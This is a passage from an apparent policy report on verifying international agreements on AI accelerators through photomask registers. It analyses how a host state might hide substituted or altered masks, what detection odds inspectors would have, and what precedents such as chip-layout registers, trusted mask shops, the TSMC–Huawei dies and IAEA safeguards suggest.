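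The host could also use the undeclared masks in a fab that inspectors have never visited. Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a covert fab for frontier AI chips today. They expect covert fabs to become more feasible if developers can eventually build dangerous systems with less computing power, because smaller and simpler fabs could then supply the chips.

### A few substituted masks

If a host replaced three masks, it would need about four blanks and 40 hours on a mask writer, allowing for rejects. A busy mask shop could hide both in its ordinary records. The substitute masks would take no extra scanner time, because they would print layers that the fab had to print anyway.

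Fingerprint checks at the scanner and exposure counts would provide the best evidence of an undeclared second mask set. The host could correct the counts only by using scanner time to expose dummy wafers.

Wafers from a partly substituted run are declared wafers, so the host has to account for them. If it delivers the chips normally, inspectors may sample them. If it diverts the chips, it has to explain why the wafers produced so few. It might report 280 wafers as scrap over a year, which would be less than half a percent of the total if the fab made 5,000 wafers of that design a month. Inspectors could check for this by examining scrapped wafers before the fab destroyed them.

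Chip samples would therefore matter more here than for a complete hidden set, whose chips can bypass the pool. They would work only if the laboratory examined the layers that had changed. Inspectors would not know which three of the 80 layers those were, and a laboratory that examined three layers of each chip would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of including a changed one.

### An altered registered mask

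A technician who cuts a connection on a registered mask uses no new blank and no mask-writer time. The scanner log looks normal because the expected mask is in the expected scanner. Perhaps only two or three people know about the change.

But every chip that the mask prints afterwards carries the change. If a laboratory can recognise the change, one chip from the affected period may be enough to reveal it. Checking the mask's pattern again would also reveal it, unless the host had already undone the change or retired the mask.

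Detection would then depend on how long the alteration lasted. If inspectors checked each mask at unpredictable times, on average once every 30 days, they would have a 28% chance of catching an alteration that lasted ten days and an 86% chance of catching one that lasted 60 days. In ten days, a host processing 5,000 wafers a month could still make about 1,700 wafers, or 100,000 large chips before losses. Inspectors could do better by checking the pattern after every repair and cleaning, and by keeping repair tools outside the area where masks move freely.

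### Printing without a conventional mask

A direct-writing machine needs no blank or mask writer, so records of blanks and mask writers would not reveal its use. If a host used one for a single layer, the registered mask for that layer would have too few exposures, just as if the host had used a substitute mask.

A meter on each registered direct writer would add independent evidence. If a fab declared that it used the machine only for research, but the meter showed that the beam had been on for a week, long enough to write one layer on 10,000 wafers, inspectors would want to see the wafers. A host that used nanoimprint instead would leave a template that inspectors could find.

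Chip samples would work as they do for substituted masks, except that a direct writer can change some chips on a wafer and leave the rest alone. If it altered one chip in 50, inspectors who took one chip from each of 150 wafers would have a 95% chance of picking an altered one, as in the earlier calculation. If they examined only five chips from a single wafer, they would usually miss the change.

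### One site or every site

If a host cheats at only one mask shop or fab, the verifier can compare that site's records with the honest records of its suppliers, customers and testers. Against a host that controls every site, the verifier has to rely on instruments it has inspected, samples it has picked itself, foreign suppliers and informants.

The table gives rough judgements, on the assumption that the register, meters and inspections are all working.

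| Case | Host that cheats at one site | Host that controls every site |
|---|---|---|
| Complete second set | Almost certain detection for thousands of wafers, likely for a few hundred | Likely for thousands of wafers if the host needs foreign blanks or memory, doubtful for a few hundred |
| A few substituted masks | Likely if inspectors check masks at the scanner | Doubtful unless the chips enter a pool that the verifier samples itself |
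| Altered registered mask | Likely if the change lasts for months, less than even if it lasts ten days | Similar if the verifier checks the mask with its own machine, otherwise unlikely |
| One layer printed without a mask | Likely if the verifier meters direct writers and counts exposures | Doubtful, and dependent on chip samples or an informant |

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about detecting a host that tries to build a whole secret chip supply chain. They think building one would be very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect it. But a host that already controls a declared supply chain needs only a small number of extra masks and a way to keep the chips away from inspectors.

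Real supply chains fall between the two columns. A chain from an American designer to TSMC is closer to the first, because no single government controls both companies. China's is closer to the second, and will move closer as its mask shops replace foreign machines and materials with Chinese ones.

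## What existing registers, trusted mask supply and past failures show

The United States and China both keep registers of chip layouts, and the US military accredits mask shops. These arrangements show how much of a layout companies will give to an official body, and that the body learns little about production as a result, although none of them was designed to check an agreement between states.

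### Registers that protect owners

In the early 1980s, a company could strip a rival's chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and make its own masks from the photographs. Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which bans unauthorised copying of a "mask work". *Protecting Semiconductor Chip Design Under The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act Of 1984* (2023), a guide by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, defines a mask work as a series of related images that forms all or part of a design for producing a chip. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, protection lasts ten years, but only if the owner registers the work. The owner must apply within two years of first selling the chip, under the U.S. Code's *Registration of claims of protection* (2024).

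China introduced a similar system in 2001. The translation in China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Draft Amendment to the Regulations* shows the same ten-year term and two-year deadline.

The two countries also require similar deposits. The American terms in the table come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposit of identifying material*, and the Chinese terms come from the *Protection of Integrated Circuit Layout Designs Regulations Implementing Rules*, which accompanied the 2001 regulations.

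| | United States | China, under the 2001 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sample chips | Four, if the chip is already on sale | Four, if the chip is already on sale |
| Picture of the layout | Every layer, enlarged at least 20 times | A copy or drawing, enlarged at least 20 times |
| What the owner may withhold if the chip is on sale | Up to two layers in every five | No allowance |
| What the owner may withhold if it is not | Any layer, with a partial version in its place | Up to half of the layout's area, in a confidential file |

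The American magnification rule dates from 1985, when a narrow wire on a chip was about a micrometre wide. Enlarged 20 times, it would be 20 micrometres wide, about a quarter of the width of a hair. A modern wire 20 nanometres wide would be enlarged to only 0.4 micrometres, too fine to see without a microscope, on a sheet more than half a metre across. An official with that sheet could recognise the main blocks of an accelerator but could not tell whether a connection was missing. China's rules also allow, but do not require, an electronic version containing all the information in the layout, which would be far more useful to a verifier.

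The American secrecy rule would let the owner of an 80-layer chip withhold 32 layers, and a cheat needs to change only one. For each withheld layer, the owner still has to submit either a printout of its design data or a picture with less than half of it blocked out. The four sample chips contain every layer in full, and the Copyright Office accepts defective chips if taking them apart would reveal the design. But the owner chooses the samples, so a dishonest owner could submit four unaltered chips.

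Both countries restrict who can see the deposits. In the United States, a member of the public must make an appointment in Washington and may not copy anything. China keeps the confidential drawings in a separate pouch, which officials open only for an infringement case or an administrative proceeding. Sheppard Mullin tells clients they need not worry about leaks. Companies evidently trust a government office with at least part of a layout when the office exists to protect them, but they might be less willing if a rival state had a say in who could see it.

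Few American owners register their mask works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2025* lists seven mask works among 415,780 registrations. The law firm Sheppard Mullin gives 279 for 2013 and none for 2020. In China, the intellectual property office's *2025知识产权统计年报* ("2025 intellectual property statistics") reports 10,302 certificates that year, but only 34 went to foreign applicants. Registration is voluntary, so owners apply only when they think legal protection is worth the effort, and a host could choose not to register a design it wanted to hide. Each register therefore probably contains at most a fraction of the designs a verifier would want to see.

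### What China changed in 2026

China replaced its 2001 layout-design regulations with State Council Decree No. 842, which took effect on 15 October 2026. Applicants must now submit a declaration of originality that identifies the original areas of the layout, their key points and their functions. Li Shunde of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says in China IP News' *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026) that this should stop owners from broadening their claims later and make disputes cheaper to settle.

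An agreement on AI chips could use the same idea. The host would mark the governance feature on the layout and declare what it does and which other circuits it controls. Experts would then know where to start, and it would be harder for the host to change its account after they found a problem.

Somebody would still have to check the declaration, and China's office mostly does not. Officials reject applications that plainly break the rules in a preliminary examination, then rely largely on complaints. Anyone who finds an improper registration can ask the office to cancel it, according to officials' answers published by CNIPA (2026). Xinhua's *China issues revised regulation on protection of IC layout-designs* (2026) reports that the new regulations also require applications to come from genuine creative work, free of fraud, which suggests that some earlier applications did not meet that standard.

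The final decree is weaker in one respect than the December 2024 draft that China IP Law Update translated. The draft would have required drawings with "all the information of the layout-design", whereas the decree requires only the necessary information. The public can ask to see paper drawings, but only courts and other state bodies that need the electronic versions for their work can access them. Designs that touch on national security follow separate secrecy rules. The implementing rules set details such as the number of samples. CNIPA proposed revised implementing rules in its *Public Consultation on Supporting Rules and Normative Documents* (2026) and took comments until 3 September.

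Chinese law also allows anyone who independently creates a layout identical to a registered one to manufacture and sell it. Two unrelated companies could therefore lawfully own masks with the same pattern. This exception makes sense in a law against copying, but it would make a mask register unworkable, because the register has to account for every additional plate.

Neither country's register has entries for individual masks, the shops that made them or the number of copies. Officials do not visit fabs to compare production with the deposit. A layout's owner has a financial reason to find out if a competitor copies it, buy the suspect chip and go to court. But under an agreement between states, the owner may be cheating, and nobody else would have the same incentive to investigate.

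### Accredited mask shops

The US military goes further and vets the companies that handle its chip designs. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits eight kinds of supplier, including designers, mask makers, foundries and test laboratories, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*. These suppliers have to maintain a chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect the chips from reverse engineering. US military buyers have to use accredited suppliers for chips designed or made specially for military use. The requirement does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which include most AI accelerators.

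DMEA describes trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The programme therefore concentrates on who handles a mask and how, and much less on the pattern on it. This approach suits a customer who already has a reliable copy of the design.

In October 2017, the two accredited mask makers were GlobalFoundries in Essex Junction, Vermont, and Photronics in Allen, Texas. Photronics and IBM were accredited to process mask data, so the programme also covered the stage at which someone could alter a pattern before the mask was written. Many accredited suppliers also ran an ordinary commercial service, and customers had to ask specifically for the trusted one. A verifier could not accept this arrangement, because a host could use the commercial service in the same building to make undeclared masks.

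The programme has had trouble keeping up with the industry. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the government was working with a single fab, whose most advanced process was 32 nanometres. Officials hoped to have access to leading-edge processes at several fabs by 2019. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that as long as foreign companies led the industry, the department could get trusted chips or the most advanced chips, but not chips that were both.

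The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also attributes some of the US Army's limited choice to a lack of technical progress among trusted foundries. It notes that the military counts only chips of 7 nanometres and below as leading-edge. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, but IBISWorld's *Designed in the US, Built Abroad* describes it as still the only commercial high-volume foundry with full trusted status.

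The small size of military orders probably explains much of this. DMEA says the government typically needs low volumes, which gives a leading foundry little reason to rearrange its production or restrict its staff. An agreement on AI accelerators would cover some of the foundries' most valuable products, so governments would have more leverage, but they would also be asking for much more, because the rules would apply to a main production line and its mask shop.

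Mask manufacturing remains one of DMEA's accredited categories, and participants at a National Academies workshop heard that the federal government had begun investing in new trusted mask capabilities. Those investments could produce some custody and staff-vetting procedures that would be useful in an agreement. The accreditation itself would be of little use to a foreign verifier, because a Chinese inspector, for example, would see a US military certificate mainly as evidence of the shop's close ties to the US government.

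### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US export rules ended the last legal way to do so. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department. Reuters then reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain.

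TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them.

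TSMC had better evidence about this chip than any inspector is likely to get, because it needed the layout, the mask data and a full set of masks to print the dies. It had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban. If Huawei's engineers had reused parts of that design, TSMC might have found the resemblance by searching its old files. But foundries do not normally search one customer's layouts for another's circuits, and customers would object if they did.

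TSMC was making exactly the chip its customer had ordered, so the masks could be perfect and the paperwork in order. But TSMC failed to recognise whose chip it was. No one can tell from a pattern of wires and transistors which company will eventually use the chip. An engineer could probably have guessed that such a large die, full of repeated arithmetic units, was meant for AI, but Sophgo also designed AI chips. TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final products and their users.

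TechInsights needed only a finished accelerator to make the discovery, and TSMC could then compare the findings with its own orders. With a mask register, inspectors who found a suspicious chip in a data centre could similarly look up its pattern and learn which shop had made the masks and who had ordered them. In the TSMC case, however, two million dies had gone to Huawei before anyone had a reason to investigate.

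If a mask register had existed while TSMC was making these dies, it could have listed every mask accurately, with Sophgo as the customer. Inspectors who compared the masks with Sophgo's layout would have found a perfect match. To learn more, they would have had to investigate Sophgo's finances and engineers, or follow the dies after they left the fab.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a due diligence rule for foundries. It requires them to presume, unless there is good evidence to the contrary, that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip and therefore needs a licence for many destinations.

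A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is on an approved list or counts as authorised. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can package the die outside China and other restricted countries and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises in 2027 and again in 2029.

The rule estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the density that the manufacturing process can achieve, so nobody has to count them or understand the circuit. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the limit corresponds to a die of roughly 330 square millimetres. An accelerator of 800 square millimetres would be far over the limit, whatever its designer claimed it was for. The customer could not lie about its size,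 because the foundry has the masks.

The rule uses masks only to measure die size, which they show reliably. It also requires the foundry to know its customer and someone the foundry can trust to package the chip. A mask register could similarly record who ordered each design and where the finished dies went. Die size would not help verify a governance feature, though, because an accelerator with the feature disabled would be as large as one with it working.

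In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule but left the foundry rule in force. Both dated from the same week in January, and the AI Diffusion Rule was a much broader set of export controls. The foundry rule treated designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries as authorised by default. That arrangement was due to expire on 13 April 2026, after which designers would need to apply for approval.

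### What inspectors learned from nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience inspecting declared nuclear facilities that might be hiding something. It requires states to describe each facility's design, and its inspectors then visit to check the description. States at first had to provide this information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, the agency's board asked for it as soon as a state decided to build, because inspectors can see much more before concrete covers the pipes.

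The mask register would likewise have the host commit to a design before the shop wrote any masks. But a nuclear plant's pipes stay roughly the same for decades, while chip revisions could force inspectors to repeat their work within months.

The IAEA's traditional metal seal has fine, accidental scratches inside its cap. The agency photographs them before inspectors use the seal and compares them with the photographs after removing it, so a forger would have to reproduce the same scratches. The proposed mask fingerprint uses the same principle.

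Cameras cover the time between inspections, but they work only while the host does not interfere with them. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, some of which monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency later said that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had produced. Masks pose a similar problem because they are also small manufactured objects, and later inspections cannot fill a gap of several months in the count. An agreement on masks would need to specify in advance what happens if the cameras stop recording, such as a halt to production until the parties agree on a new inventory.

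### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer parallel to chip production. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25 and had previously made the SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the plant and monitored its gates from 1988 until 2001. They X-rayed part of the missile inside its canister and could have a few canisters opened each year.

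Missile inspectors had the same task as a verifier at a fab: telling a permitted product from a very similar forbidden one without learning all its secrets. Their task was manageable because a missile stage is several metres long, so they could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. A carrier of 25 wafers can hold about 1,500 large chips, and a mask is smaller than the carrier, so guards at a fab would have to search almost everything that left. X-rays of a package would also not show whether a thin wire inside the chip was connected.

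### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing seriously wrong. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraqi scientists had also put undeclared uranium into one of the declared reactors and later separated a few grams of plutonium from material they had irradiated in secret.

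A host could use a registered scanner in much the same way, by loading undeclared masks between inspections. If inspectors came only twice a year on known dates, the host would have months to print from those masks.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can choose to adopt. It lets inspectors ask to enter any building on a declared site, sometimes with two hours' notice. For masks, equivalent access would have to include research laboratories, repair rooms and fabs that supposedly print only older chips. The protocol also lets inspectors swab walls and equipment, because work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Writing a mask leaves no such residue, so swabs could not show whether the last pattern included the governance feature.

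### Why a mask is not like plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can track plutonium and enriched uranium much as accountants track money. They measure what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains, and investigate any difference. A state cannot replace missing material by copying what it still has. It needs a reactor or an enrichment plant to produce more, and those are large, slow and difficult to hide.

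A verifier can count mask blanks as the IAEA weighs uranium, but the count does not show what pattern the shop drew on them, and the host can copy a pattern from a file. Small discrepancies also matter more for masks. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a loss of a few grams is not an immediate danger, whereas one substituted mask could disable the governance feature on hundreds of thousands of chips.

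Destroying a mask is also less final than giving up plutonium. A state that gives up eight kilograms of plutonium needs months or years to produce the same amount again, but a state that gives up a mask could have a replacement from its mask shop within days if it keeps the file and has a blank available.
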